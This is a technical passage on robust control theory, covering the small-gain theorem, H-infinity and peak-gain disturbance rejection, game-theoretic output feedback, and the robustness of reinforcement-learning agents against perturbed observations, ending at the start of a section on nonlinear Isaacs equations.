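‖z‖ ≤ γ‖d‖/(1 − γδ).

The output stays finite, so the loop remains stable for every Δ with gain below 1/γ, even if Δ is nonlinear and changes over time. This is the small-gain theorem, which Zames proved in 1966: a loop of two stable systems is stable if the product of their gains is less than 1.

For the boat, the simplest model error is w = δ₁x + δ₂u. The true plant is then dx/dt = δ₁x + (1 + δ₂)u, and the gain of the error is √(δ₁² + δ₂²). The LQ regulator has a gain of 1.414, so it tolerates any such error with a gain below 1/1.414 = 0.707. This limit is exact, as the error with δ₁ = 0.5 and δ₂ = −0.5 shows. Its gain is 0.707. With this error, the engine delivers half the expected speed, and without control the boat drifts away from its mark at a rate of 0.5. Under the LQ control u = −x, the engine only cancels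 the drift, so the boat never returns. The γ = 1.1 design tolerates errors with gains up to 0.92 and brings the same boat back at a rate of 0.70.

The theorem applies only to errors that take z as their input and feed into w, and even some common errors of this form are too large for it. If the engine responds to each command after a delay h, the error δ₂ has a gain of 2 at some frequencies, far more than the theorem allows for any design in the table. A direct calculation shows that the boat nevertheless remains stable as long as Ph is less than π/2. The LQ regulator therefore withstands a delay of up to 1.57 time units, the γ = 1.1 design 0.65 and the γ = 1.01 design 0.22. Lowering γ towards γ* makes the boat more robust to the errors the theorem covers but less tolerant of delay.

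A designer who expects delays has to include them in the model, choose an output that penalises fast control action, or change where the disturbances enter. Stan's handout places one disturbance at the plant's input and another at its measurement, and uses the reciprocal of the resulting gain to measure the loop's stability margin. Two ordinary Riccati equations, neither containing γ, then give the largest possible margin without a search.

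### What the designer has to supply

The guarantee holds only while the plant behaves as modeled, as with the car at full throttle. Suppose the boat has a top speed of 1 and meets a current of 1.2 for ten time units. The current's energy is 14.4, so the γ = 1.1 design would keep the output energy to at most 17.4 if engine power were unlimited. The real engine reaches full power within one time unit, and the boat then drifts downstream at 0.2. By the time the current stops, the output energy has passed 28. The disturbance has finite energy, as the theorem requires, but the bound fails because the plant is no longer linear once the engine reaches full power.

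The value of γ also means little without the weights. The cruise-control model has one state variable, and the steady-disturbance argument gives its optimal level as

γ* = 1/√(0.0101²/q + 1.32²/r),

where q is the weight on the squared speed error and r the weight on the squared throttle change. A designer who considers an error of 1 m/s as bad as a throttle change of 0.05 sets q = 1 and r = 400, and γ* is 15.0. If the equivalent throttle change is 0.1, then r = 100 and γ* falls to 7.6. The car and the hills are the same in both cases. A lower γ is evidence of a better controller only when the outputs and their weights are the same.

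The matrix D is a similar choice, since it determines where the imagined opponent can push. The guarantee does not cover a disturbance that enters the plant elsewhere, however little energy it has.

### When the worst-case feedback is not an equilibrium

Mageirou showed in *Values and strategies for infinite time linear quadratic games* (1976) that, on an infinite horizon, the disturbance player's strategy can fail even though the Riccati equation gives the game's value correctly.

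The boat has this problem at every γ from just above 1 up to √2. Suppose γ = 1.1 and the player commits to the feedback w = 1.98x. If the boat starts at x = 1 and the controller replies with u = −2.40x, the payoff is 2.40, the value of the game. But if the controller turns off the engine instead, the current carries the boat away faster and faster, and the payoff changes at the rate x² − 4.76x², where the second term is the player's penalty for using the current. The payoff therefore falls to minus infinity. Since the controller gains by deviating alone, the two feedback strategies are not a saddle point.

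Many formulations exclude this reply, because a designer does not want to lose the boat even if doing so wins the game. *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Two-Person Zero-Sum Differential Games in an Infinite Horizon* (Sun, Yong and Zhang, 2014), which also allows random noise, admits only pairs of controls that keep the expected integral of the squared state finite. In this setting, closed-loop saddle points exist when the Riccati equation has a solution that meets a stabilising condition. With controls restricted in this way, the boat's two feedback strategies form a saddle point for every γ above 1.

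The player can also avoid the trap without such a rule. Mageirou uses solutions of a differential Riccati equation to construct strategies that come as close to the value as desired. For the boat, the player can use the time-varying P of the game that ends at time T, and stop at T. With γ = 1.1 and T = 5, this secures 97 per cent of the value against any controller, including one that turns off the engine. A longer T brings the figure closer to 100 per cent.

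The controller's guaranteed bound holds even if the disturbance player has no best strategy, because the proof does not depend on that player's strategy.

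## An oscillator facing energy-bounded and peak-bounded disturbances

The H-infinity norm measures a disturbance by its energy. A designer can also measure a disturbance by its peak, which is its largest size at any moment. The peak gain of a plant is the largest ratio of output peak to disturbance peak. For the speed of the car under the rule u = −0.5x, the energy gain and the peak gain are both 1.49, because the worst disturbance of either kind is a long, steady push. The two gains differ for a plant that oscillates.

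The standard example is a mass on a spring with light friction,

d²x/dt² + 2ζ dx/dt + x = w, with output z = x.

This plant has the transfer function 1/(s² + 2ζs + 1), with damping ratio ζ = 0.1 and no controller. After a kick, the mass swings back and forth about once every 6.3 time units and loses 27 per cent of its amplitude every half-cycle.

### The two worst disturbances

The energy gain is the peak of the frequency response, 1/(2ζ√(1 − ζ²)), or about 5.03. A long sine wave at the resonant frequency, ω ≈ 0.99, approaches this gain. It must be long because the oscillation takes time to build up; ten cycles give a ratio of only about 4.6.

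For the peak gain, let h(t) be the displacement t time units after a unit kick. The displacement at time T adds up the effects of all earlier pushes:

x(T) = ∫ h(T − t) w(t) dt.

If w must stay between −1 and 1, this integral is largest when w always pushes at full strength and has the same sign as h(T − t). The peak gain is therefore the integral of |h|. The first half-swing contributes an area of 1 + q, where q = exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)) ≈ 0.729, and each later half-swing contributes q times as much as the one before. The total is

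(1 + q)/(1 − q) = coth(πζ/(2√(1 − ζ²))) ≈ 6.39.

The worst peak-bounded disturbance is therefore a square wave that reverses every 3.16 time units. It brings the displacement to 5.88 in eight half-swings. Under a constant push of the same strength, the mass peaks at 1.73 and then settles at 1. The square wave displaces the mass more than a sine wave of the same height because it contains a resonant sine wave of amplitude 4/π, or 1.27, which the oscillator amplifies about five times.

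### Shocks and persistent disturbances

Energy is a good measure for shocks and gusts that die out. A blow of strength 10 that lasts 0.1 time units has an energy of 10. The displacement of this oscillator never exceeds its H2 norm, 1.58, times the square root of the disturbance energy, so the blow moves the mass by at most 5.0. The actual displacement is about 0.86. A designer who knows only that the disturbance peaks at 10 has to allow for a displacement of 63.9.

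For a disturbance that never stops, the peak bound eventually gives the tighter limit. A wind of strength at most 1 can have an energy of 100 after 100 time units and 10,000 after 10,000. The energy-based limit on displacement grows from 15.8 to 158 between those times, although no such wind can move the mass further than 6.39. The energy gain still limits the root-mean-square displacement to 5.03 over any period that starts from rest, but this average does not rule out a brief, larger displacement. Peak bounds suit persistent wind, a sensor with a constant bias, and an actuator whose error cannot exceed its range.

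For a stable linear plant with one input and one output, the peak gain is never smaller than the energy gain. *Comparison of peak and RMS gains for discrete-time systems* (Boyd and Doyle, 1987) proved that it is also at most 2n + 1 times as large, where n is the number of state variables. The same limit holds in continuous time. For the oscillator, it allows a peak gain of up to 25.1, about four times the true value. An H-infinity design therefore also limits the peak gain, but this guarantee weakens as the controller becomes more complex, because n includes the controller's state variables. *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems* (1992) gives upper and lower bounds on the tail of the impulse response, which a designer can use to calculate the peak gain to any accuracy.

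### Designing for the peak

The subject began in the 1940s, when Bulgakov asked how far a bounded input could push a system from its target by a given time. Soviet researchers studied the question extensively, but few Western researchers knew of their work. In *Optimal rejection of persistent bounded disturbances*, Vidyasagar (1986) posed the problem of designing a controller that minimises the largest output amplitude over all inputs of unit amplitude. The field is called L1-optimal control, after the integral of |h|.

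In 1987 Dahleh and Pearson showed how to solve such problems by linear programming. In discrete time, the peak gain is |h₀| + |h₁| + |h₂| + …, where the h's are the successive responses of the controlled plant to a unit impulse. For the controller to stabilise the plant, the h's must satisfy linear equations imposed by the plant's unstable modes. If we write each h as the difference of two non-negative numbers and minimise the sum of all those non-negative numbers, both the objective and the constraints are linear.

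In the simplest problems, the L1-optimal response to a kick ends after a finite number of steps, but the controller may need many state variables to achieve this. An H-infinity controller needs no more state variables than the plant model has, and none if it can measure the full state. Diaz-Bobillo and Dahleh showed in 1992 that an L1-optimal linear controller may need memory even when it can measure the full state. *A Comparison of Frequency Domain Design and l1 Optimal Control* (1991) found that frequency-domain methods generally gave much simpler controllers for the same size of disturbance.

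Stoorvogel showed in 1995 that, for some linear plants, a nonlinear controller can achieve a lower peak gain than any linear one. If the plant is uncertain, a controller can switch between control laws as it runs. *Optimal asymptotic robust performance via non linear controllers* derives a switching controller that is optimal in the long run against persistent bounded disturbances, with separate bounds on the initial transient.

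### A price on energy and a fixed budget

The H-infinity game penalizes the disturbance's energy with weight γ² but does not limit the total. A hard budget limits the total to α without penalizing energy within that limit. Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings found that the optimal controller under a hard budget is linear only near the origin.

One decision by the boat's pilot is enough to show why. Suppose that the boat is a distance x from its mark, the pilot moves it by u, and the current then moves it by w. The cost is u² + (x + u + w)². This is a small case of the one-stage problem that Rawlings and Mannini (2025) solve in *Optimal feedback solutions to the disturbance attenuation regulator*. If w² can be at most α, the current does most harm by pushing the boat away from the mark with its full strength, √α. For positive x, the pilot's best move is

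u = −x if x ≤ √α, and u = −(x + √α)/2 if x > √α.

Near the mark, the pilot cancels the whole offset, as an H-infinity controller would in the limit of the lowest workable disturbance penalty, γ² = 1. Far away, the rule approaches the LQ regulator's −x/2. A fixed penalty would give a single linear rule for every x, so reproducing the budget rule outside the linear region requires a penalty that increases with x, given by γ² = (1 + x/√α)/2. For example, γ² is 2 when x is three times √α.

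With more than one step, the controller must also track how much energy the disturbance has left. *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A* (Mannini and Rawlings, 2026) treats this remaining energy as an additional state variable. After each step, the controller subtracts |w|² from it, solves a convex problem in one unknown to find the new multiplier on the energy constraint, and computes its feedback from a Riccati recursion. The region where the optimal rule is linear is an ellipsoid that shrinks as the remaining energy falls. The largest example, with 300 state variables, took about ten seconds per step, which is too slow to control many machines.

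Van den Broek, Engwerda and Schumacher (2000), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Linear Systems with L2-bounded Disturbances*, solved a continuous-time version with linear feedback. They found a saddle point for most starting states, but the feedback gain depends on the starting state. They suggested using the current state in place of the starting state, which makes the controller nonlinear, and left its properties for later work.

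An energy budget also models an opponent better than it models wind, because it lets the disturbance save energy for the most damaging moment. Mannini and Rawlings (2026) make this objection in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II* and solve the problem with a separate limit on the disturbance at each step. They keep a quadratic cost, so they minimise the worst-case average energy of the state and control, whereas L1 design minimises the worst-case peak.

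In Mannini and Rawlings's example with one state variable, the LQ regulator has a Riccati value of 0.55 and the H-infinity controller has one of 1.2. When the disturbance's total energy is bounded and the starting state is large, the optimal value settles between the two. When the disturbance is bounded at each step instead, the optimal value stays close to 1.2 for most of the run wherever the state starts, because new disturbances keep arriving after the controller has corrected the initial offset. H-infinity feedback may therefore be nearly optimal against persistent disturbances if the designer cares about the long-run average. The evidence is numerical, and Mannini and Rawlings leave a general proof open.

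Rawlings and Mannini compared the LQ regulator with the worst-case controller under ordinary conditions, simulating a car suspension on bumps, ramps and other road shapes, and a chemical reactor with varying feed. The LQ regulator did better in about 70 per cent of cases for each system.

### Limits per step in reinforcement learning

*Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) points out that most work on robust reinforcement learning lets the adversary perturb the agent's observations or actions by up to a fixed amount ε at every step. This is a peak bound, as are the force limits in the 2017 robot experiments.

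An H-infinity guarantee would give only a loose bound on the effect of such an adversary, even if the robot and its controller were linear. Over N steps, the perturbation's energy can reach ε²N, so the guarantee limits the total output energy to γ²ε²N. In a run of 1,000 steps, that limit would permit a single output as large as about 32γε, and a walking robot may fall after one large sway. Boyd and Doyle's inequality gives a tighter limit for a linear system with few state variables, but it does not apply to a neural network controlling a nonlinear robot.

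A per-step limit also allows the wind to blow hard from the south-east at one step and from the north-west at the next. Liang and colleagues therefore add a second limit, ε̄, on how much the perturbation can change between consecutive steps, and call perturbations that satisfy it temporally coupled. The second limit has no effect once ε̄ exceeds 2ε, because the perturbation can then reverse completely in one step.

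Khaisongkram and Banjerdpongchai, in *On Computing the Worst-Case Norm of Convolution Systems*, compare ways to compute the worst response to an input with bounded size and bounded rate of change. The effect of the rate limit depends on how quickly the plant moves. Suppose the disturbance on our oscillator stays between −1 and 1. If it can change by at most 2 per time unit, the worst displacement falls only slightly, from 6.39 to about 6.2. If it can change by at most 0.2 per time unit, it cannot reverse within a half-swing, and the worst displacement falls to 2.08.

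For a fixed agent, the second limit can never make the best possible attack stronger, because every coupled attack also satisfies the ordinary limit. But Liang and colleagues found the opposite with trained adversaries. When they relaxed ε̄ for an adversary attacking WocaR-PPO, an existing robust method, the agent's reward went up. They explain that a smaller set of attacks is easier to search. If so, training under the looser limit failed to find stronger attacks that the limit allowed, and an agent's reward under the strongest trained attack can overstate its worst-case reward.

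The paper's method, GRAD, keeps a collection of agents and a collection of adversaries. It fills in a table with the average reward for each pairing and computes an equilibrium of the game defined by that table, which gives each side a probability distribution over its collection. It then trains a new agent against the mixture of adversaries and a new adversary against the mixture of agents, adds both to the collections and repeats the process.

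Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on five simulated robots, usually with ε̄ = ε/5. They trained each configuration ten times, trained new adversaries against the resulting agents and reported the run with median robustness. Under coupled attacks on observations, GRAD's average reward was 45 per cent higher than that of the strongest competing method. For the humanoid robot under attacks on its actions, the margin was 40 per cent with coupling and 17 per cent without it. Under coupled attacks on both observations and actions, GRAD led by 30 per cent in several tasks and by at least 10 per cent in all.

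In another test, the second limit restricted how far each perturbation could be from the average of the last ten. GRAD scored 2,736 on the humanoid, compared with 2,017 for WocaR-PPO. On the HalfCheetah robot, the scores were 4,439 and 4,228, a difference smaller than the reported spread of either score.

Longer training may account for part of these margins. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the three simpler robots and 20 million on the other two, while the competing methods that alternate between training an agent and an adversary ran for 2 million or 10 million, depending on the task. One of those methods also trained against coupled attacks, so exposure to such attacks does not by itself explain GRAD's lead.

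Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD converges to an approximate equilibrium, but only for runs of finite length with a fixed number of discrete actions, whereas the five robots have continuous actions. The proof also assumes that every newly trained policy is close to the best reply to the opponent's mixture, and the experiment with ε̄ suggests that trained adversaries can fail to meet this assumption.

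## When the adversary also corrupts the measurements

So far we have assumed that the boat's pilot knows exactly how far the boat is from its mark. A real pilot reads that distance from an instrument, and the instrument's error is part of the disturbance. *The Continuous-Time Problem with Imperfect-State Measurements* (Başar and Bernhard, 2008) uses the same disturbance w in the equations for the plant and the measurement, so one imagined opponent can disturb both. Reinforcement learning researchers study a related problem, in which an adversary alters what the agent observes.

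### One opponent with two inputs

With an imperfect instrument, the boat's equations become

dx/dt = u + w₁, y = x + w₂, z = (x, u),

where w₁ is the current and w₂ is the instrument's error. The controller sees only y. The opponent pays for both inputs from one account, at the same price γ² per unit of energy, and can divide its spending between them as it likes.

For a general linear plant, let the measurement be y = Cx + Ew, write N for EEᵀ, and suppose that separate parts of w disturb the plant and the measurement. Bernhard gives the solution in terms of two Riccati equations. One is the state-feedback equation for P from the earlier game. The other is

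AΣ + ΣAᵀ + DDᵀ − ΣCᵀN⁻¹CΣ + γ⁻²ΣQΣ = 0,

where Σ is a matrix and not a summation sign. Without its last term, this is the equation of the Kalman filter, the standard estimator for linear plants with random noise, and Σ measures the uncertainty about the state. The two solutions must also satisfy a coupling condition,

ρ(ΣP) < γ²,

where ρ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue.

Doyle and colleagues proved that a stabilising controller can keep the gain strictly below γ if and only if both equations have suitable non-negative solutions and the coupling condition holds. Bernhard's article states these conditions for "γ ≤ γ*", which must be a misprint, because no controller achieves a level below γ*.

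For the boat, A is zero and every other coefficient is 1, so the two equations are identical and

P = Σ = 1/√(1 − 1/γ²).

The product ΣP equals γ²/(γ² − 1), which is less than γ² only if γ² > 2. The optimal attenuation level γ* therefore rises from 1 to √2, or about 1.41. If the measurement is y = x + e·w₂, where e is the size of the error caused by one unit of disturbance, the same calculation gives γ* = √(1 + e²). This equals 1 for a perfect instrument (e = 0) and about 2.24 for e = 2.

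### Hiding the boat

An example shows what the coupling condition means. Suppose the opponent lets the current carry the boat slowly away from its mark and sets the instrument's error to w₂ = −x, so that the reading is always zero. The pilot has to leave the engine off, because a boat sitting on its mark in still water would give the same reading, and using the engine there would make the payoff J positive.

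The opponent is penalized for the current and the false readings but gains x² while the boat drifts. Given enough time, the lowest net penalty for moving the boat a distance x₀ undetected is γ²x₀²/Σ. The opponent can then stop falsifying the readings and play the earlier game from x₀, which is worth Px₀² even against a pilot who now sees everything. The plan yields a net gain if P > γ²/Σ, or equivalently ΣP > γ².

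At γ = 1.3, the opponent incurs a penalty of 1.08x₀² for hiding the boat and gains 1.57x₀² from the rest of the game, so it can make its net gain arbitrarily large by choosing a large x₀. At γ = 1.5, the penalty is 1.68x₀², which exceeds the gain of 1.34x₀². The two are equal at γ = √2. With several state variables, the eigenvalue condition ensures that the opponent can't achieve a net gain this way in any direction of the state space.

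### An estimate that depends on the objective

When the noise is random, designers can use certainty equivalence. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical version for linear plants with quadratic costs, in which the controller computes the state estimate with the smallest mean square error and applies the best state-feedback rule to it. The estimate does not depend on which quantities the designer wants to keep small.

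Bernhard's solution uses a min-max version of this principle, which he published with Alain Rapaport in 1996. The controller considers every position x in which the boat might be and adds two amounts. One is the largest payoff that the opponent could have collected so far, given the readings, if the boat is now at x. For a linear plant, this is a constant minus γ²(x − x̌)²/Σ, where x̌ is the position that fits the past best in this sense. The other is Px², the payoff still to come. The controller then acts as if the boat were at the position with the largest total,

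x̂ = x̌ / (1 − ΣP/γ²).

The estimate x̌ is the position the opponent would most prefer, given what the pilot has seen. A position far from x̌ would have required larger disturbances, but it would also be worse for the pilot. If the coupling condition fails, the total has no maximum, so the estimate does not exist.

The general controller computes x̂ directly from the readings:

dx̂/dt = (A − BR⁻¹BᵀP + γ⁻²DDᵀP)x̂ + (I − γ⁻²ΣP)⁻¹ΣCᵀN⁻¹(y − Cx̂),
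u = −R⁻¹BᵀPx̂.

The term γ⁻²DDᵀPx̂ has no counterpart in a Kalman filter. It adds the worst disturbance from the state-feedback game, as if the opponent were currently playing it. Doyle and colleagues show that, if this disturbance is present, the filter is the best estimator of the control action the pilot would take with full information. They also point out that an H2 designer can estimate the state once and use the result for any output, whereas the best H-infinity estimator depends on the output being estimated.

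The table shows what happens to the boat as γ falls. The exaggeration factor is x̂/x̌, and the filter gain is the weight on y − x̂. The last column is the actual worst-case gain from current and instrument error together.

| Level γ | P and Σ | Exaggeration factor | Filter gain | Gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 1.155 | 1.5 | 1.73 | 1.84 |
| 1.5 | 1.342 | 5 | 6.71 | 1.50 |
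| towards √2 | 1.414 | unlimited | unlimited | 1.41 |

The first row is the LQG controller, which uses an ordinary Kalman filter. At γ = 1.5, the pilot responds as if the boat's distance from its mark were five times x̌.

In the last row, the filter follows each new reading so quickly that it keeps no trace of earlier ones, and the controller becomes u = −√2·y. This rule has a gain of exactly √2 at every frequency, and no controller with memory can do better in the worst case. But it would handle random noise poorly because it passes rapid instrument errors straight to the engine, and ideal white noise would require infinite engine power.

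### When one estimate is not enough

A single state estimate may not be enough to control a nonlinear plant, because the plant might be in either of two equally bad states that call for opposite actions. In *Robust H∞ Output Feedback Control for Nonlinear Systems*, James and Baras (1995) instead have the controller store, for every state x, the worst cost so far that is consistent with the past controls and readings and with the plant now being at x. They call this function the information state. The controller updates it with each new reading and chooses its action from the whole function.

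James and Baras prove that if any controller can solve the problem from the measurements, a controller based on the information state can too. Min-max certainty equivalence holds only in special cases, but it greatly simplifies the computation when it does. In the linear-quadratic game, the information state is a parabola of known width, so the controller only has to follow its peak. In general, this function has no such short description, and the controller has to solve a dynamic programming problem over functions.

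An unknown parameter can cause this difficulty even in an otherwise linear plant. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that the information state for such problems is generally not finite-dimensional. Explicit controllers exist for some cases, including one with a single state variable and a parameter whose sign is unknown. Vinnicombe's controller for that case estimates the parameter by least squares and acts as if the estimate were correct.

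### State-adversarial Markov decision processes

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies learned agents with corrupted observations. It defines a state-adversarial Markov decision process, which is an ordinary one plus a set B(s) of false observations that the adversary may use in each state s. At every step, the adversary picks a state ν(s) from B(s) and shows it to the agent, which chooses its action as if ν(s) were real. The reward and the next state still depend on the true state s. In most of the experiments, B(s) contains every observation that differs from s by at most ε in each coordinate.

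If the agent's policy is fixed and has no memory, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the adversary's action is the state it displays. The agent's value under that adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + βV(s′)],

where the sum runs over all actions a and next states s′. Solving for the best agent is harder. Zhang and colleagues prove that there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every starting state, even among policies that choose actions at random.

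Their example has three places in a ring and two actions, "stay" and "move on". The agent gets a reward of 1 for moving on from place 1 or for staying in place 2 or 3. With β = 0.99 and true observations, it can get a discounted total of 100 from any starting place. The adversary may show the agent any of the three places. If the agent keeps its usual policy, the adversary shows it place 2 when it is in place 1, and place 1 otherwise, so the agent always takes the wrong action and gets no reward.

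An agent that decides by coin toss earns 50 wherever it starts. An agent that always stays earns 100 starting from place 2 or 3 but nothing from place 1. To earn 100 from place 2, a memoryless agent has to stay whatever it sees, so it can never leave place 1. No memoryless policy can therefore earn 100 from place 2 and also earn 50 from place 1.

### Penalising sensitivity

The same paper bounds the damage that the worst adversary can do to a given policy. The loss of value is at most

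2[1 + β/(1 − β)²] · R_max · d,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and d is the largest change that a permitted false observation can make to the agent's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance. If the agent acts in almost the same way on every observation within B(s), the adversary has little influence.

For typical discount factors, the bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee. With β = 0.99, the factor in front of d is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while no two policies can differ in value by more than 200 times that reward. The bound therefore improves on this trivial limit only if d is below about 0.01. Its main use is to motivate a training penalty.

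Zhang and colleagues add this penalty to several learning methods, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update changes the policy. Their version, SA-PPO, penalises the square of the largest change that a false observation near each visited state could cause in the agent's average action. It can search for that observation with noisy gradient steps, or compute an upper bound on the change from a simplified, convex description of the network.

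On a simulated humanoid, ordinary PPO scored 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. SA-PPO with the gradient search scored 6,624 and 6,074. On the one-legged Hopper, the penalty raised the score under attack only from 733 to 1,403. Simply training PPO on attacked observations for half of its steps lowered its humanoid score to 234, even without an attack.

### Training with a learned attacker

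A smooth policy can still be bad if it relies on precise observations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, show this in a grid world where the agent's values are exact and no neural network is involved. The adversary can show the agent a neighbouring cell instead of its true one. It repeatedly leads the agent into traps when the agent follows the policy that is best under true observations.

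The ATLA training method relies on the fact that attacking a fixed agent is an ordinary learning problem. A second network, the adversary, observes the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the program clips to the permitted size. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. Training alternates between updating the adversary with the agent fixed and updating the agent with the adversary fixed.

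In the second phase, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which observations give only indirect evidence about the state. The best policy generally depends on past observations and actions, so Zhang and colleagues also tried agents with an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next.

They trained 21 agents for each configuration and tested each agent against six types of attack, including hundreds of separately tuned adversaries. They reported the agent with median robustness, and the table gives that agent's average reward under the attack that reduced it most.

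| Robot | PPO | PPO with memory | SA-PPO | ATLA | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

The combination of all three ingredients had the best score on every robot. The paper's text says ATLA without memory beats SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but these scores show the opposite. On Ant, which has 111 state variables, the learned adversary helped little without the smoothness penalty.

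Memory alone did not make PPO robust, and it made PPO perform worse on HalfCheetah. Agents trained with ATLA scored higher with memory on all four robots. On Walker2d, the gain was 1,006 points, about as large as the standard deviations between runs of the same agent (915 and 1,132). On HalfCheetah, the gain was 315 points, much smaller than the standard deviations of 2,097 and 1,488.

### Whether control theory explains the benefit of memory

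The H-infinity controller also has memory, but corrupted readings do not by themselves make memory necessary. In the boat example, the memoryless rule u = −√2·y achieves the best possible level.

A controller needs memory when the measurements leave out part of the state. Suppose the engine accelerates the boat instead of setting its speed directly, and the pilot reads only the position. Under any rule u = −ky with k > 0, the boat swings back and forth forever, even in still water with a perfect instrument. A controller that infers the speed from earlier readings can bring the boat to rest. This reason for memory does not apply to the state-adversarial problem, where the agent sees an altered copy of the whole state.

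Memory can help there by preserving information that the adversary has not altered. Suppose the agent in the three-place ring also remembers whether its last action earned a reward. It can stay once, and if it earns nothing, it must be in place 1, so it moves on and then stays there. This earns 99 if it starts in place 1 and 100 if it starts in either of the other two, whatever the adversary displays. Remembering its own past actions can help the agent similarly.

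Memory does not help against some attacks. If the boat's instrument always reads ε too high and there is no current, every reading is consistent with the previous ones, so the pilot cannot tell the error from a real offset. No controller can guarantee a final position closer to the mark than ε, and a simple rule without memory can guarantee a final position within ε.

The POMDP argument also assumes that the adversary commits to a fixed rule before the agent chooses its policy, whereas a worst-case guarantee requires the opposite order. In the grid world, a controller with eight memory states nearly eliminated the effect of the attack, but that adversary had been trained against the earlier, memoryless agent. The robot experiments are better evidence because they include adversaries trained against each finished agent. Even so, the theorem showing that the attacker's problem is an ordinary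 Markov decision process applies only to agents without memory. To be sure of finding the worst attack on a recurrent agent, the adversary may also need to track what the agent remembers.

### Priced errors and bounded errors

The limits on the two opponents lead to different attacks. In the H-infinity game, the opponent can hide the boat at any distance from its mark, but the penalty grows with the square of that distance and counts toward the same total as the penalty for the current. An adversary with a fixed limit ε can hide the boat only within ε of its mark, but it can do so at every step without penalty. In the standard state-adversarial problem, the adversary also cannot change the true dynamics, so it cannot combine a false reading with a push.

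The evidence for robustness also differs. For a linear plant, two Riccati equations and one inequality determine whether a controller can keep the gain below γ against every disturbance of finite energy. In reinforcement learning, an agent's score under attack can overstate its worst-case score, as in the experiments with temporally coupled attacks. On Ant, the ordinary PPO agent scored 268 under the strongest attack from the 2020 paper and −872 under the learned attack from 2021. SA-PPO scored 3,412 and 2,511 under the same two attacks.

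Certificates are possible for some learned agents. In the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues also tested Atari agents that choose from a short list of actions, and calculated how many of their actions would stay the same under every permitted change to the pixels. If every action in a run is certified in this way, the adversary cannot affect that run. An agent trained with a gradient-based version of the penalty won every point of Pong under attack, but the calculation could not certify any of its actions. The attack test could not prove that this agent was safe, though it may have been.

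*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) questions using one limit on attack size for all states. Its example is an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. On open ground, an adversary can remove almost all the information in the observation and the agent can still recover. On the bridge, the same attack makes the task impossible, so the agent learns nothing from it. The proposed method varies the size of the attack from state to state, so that an agent adapted to the attack could still recover a chosen share of the return that the worst attack would take away. The paper reports that training this way with intermediate shares gave better results over a wide range of attack sizes than training with a fixed or randomly chosen limit.

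*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 methods, including ATLA with and without the smoothness penalty, under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. The robust methods did better on average than the standard ones, but both groups did markedly worse as the disturbances grew. The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well, so a method trained on false observations is not necessarily the best choice when faulty sensors are expected.

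## Nonlinear games: aircraft collision avoidance and safety filters for robots

For nonlinear plants, such as a turning aircraft or a walking robot, the Isaacs equation replaces the Riccati equation. Control theorists first used it to extend the H-infinity gain bound to these plants. Roboticists now use it mostly with a different payoff, to find the states from which a machine can stay safe.

### The gain bound for a nonlinear plant

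Suppose the control and the disturbance still enter the plant linearly, but everything else may depend on the state in any smooth way:

dx/dt = a(x) + b(x)u + d(x)w, with |z|² = q(x) + |u|².

Arjan van der Schaft published the theory for controllers that read the full state in 1992, and Alberto Isidori and Alessandro Astolfi treated incomplete measurements in the same year. With full state readings, the designer looks for a function V(x) ≥ 0, equal to zero at the resting state, that satisfies

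∇V·a + q − ¼|bᵀ∇V|² + |dᵀ∇V|²/(4γ²) ≤ 0.

This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs (HJI) inequality. The third term comes from the controller's best choice, u = −½bᵀ∇V, and the fourth from the worst disturbance, w = dᵀ∇V/(2γ²). For a linear plant we have a = Ax, b = B, d = D and q = xᵀQx. If we try V = xᵀPx, whose gradient is 2Px, the inequality becomes

xᵀ(AᵀP + PA + Q − PBBᵀP + γ⁻²PDDᵀP)x ≤ 0.

With equality, this is the game Riccati equation for R = I.

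As in the linear case, V acts as a storage function that the disturbance increases and the output decreases, which gives the gain bound. But a suitable V may exist only near the resting state. Van der Schaft showed that such a local solution exists whenever the linearised plant meets the Riccati condition for the same γ.

The boat shows what a local solution proves. Suppose a mooring line pulls it towards its mark, with a pull that weakens with distance:

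dx/dt = −x/(1 + x²) + u + w.

Near the mark, the line acts like a spring, and the linearised boat has γ* = 0.71. Far away, the line contributes almost nothing, so the boat behaves like the unmoored one, with γ* = 1. For γ = 0.9, the inequality has a solution only up to 1.03 units from the mark, where V reaches 1.05. Since V can grow by at most γ² times the disturbance energy, a current with total energy below 1.05/0.81, or about 1.3, cannot push the boat out of this region. The gain bound of 0.9 therefore holds for all such currents if the boat starts on its mark. It cannot hold for every current, because a long and very strong one forces almost any controller to use about as much energy as the current.

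### Solutions with creases

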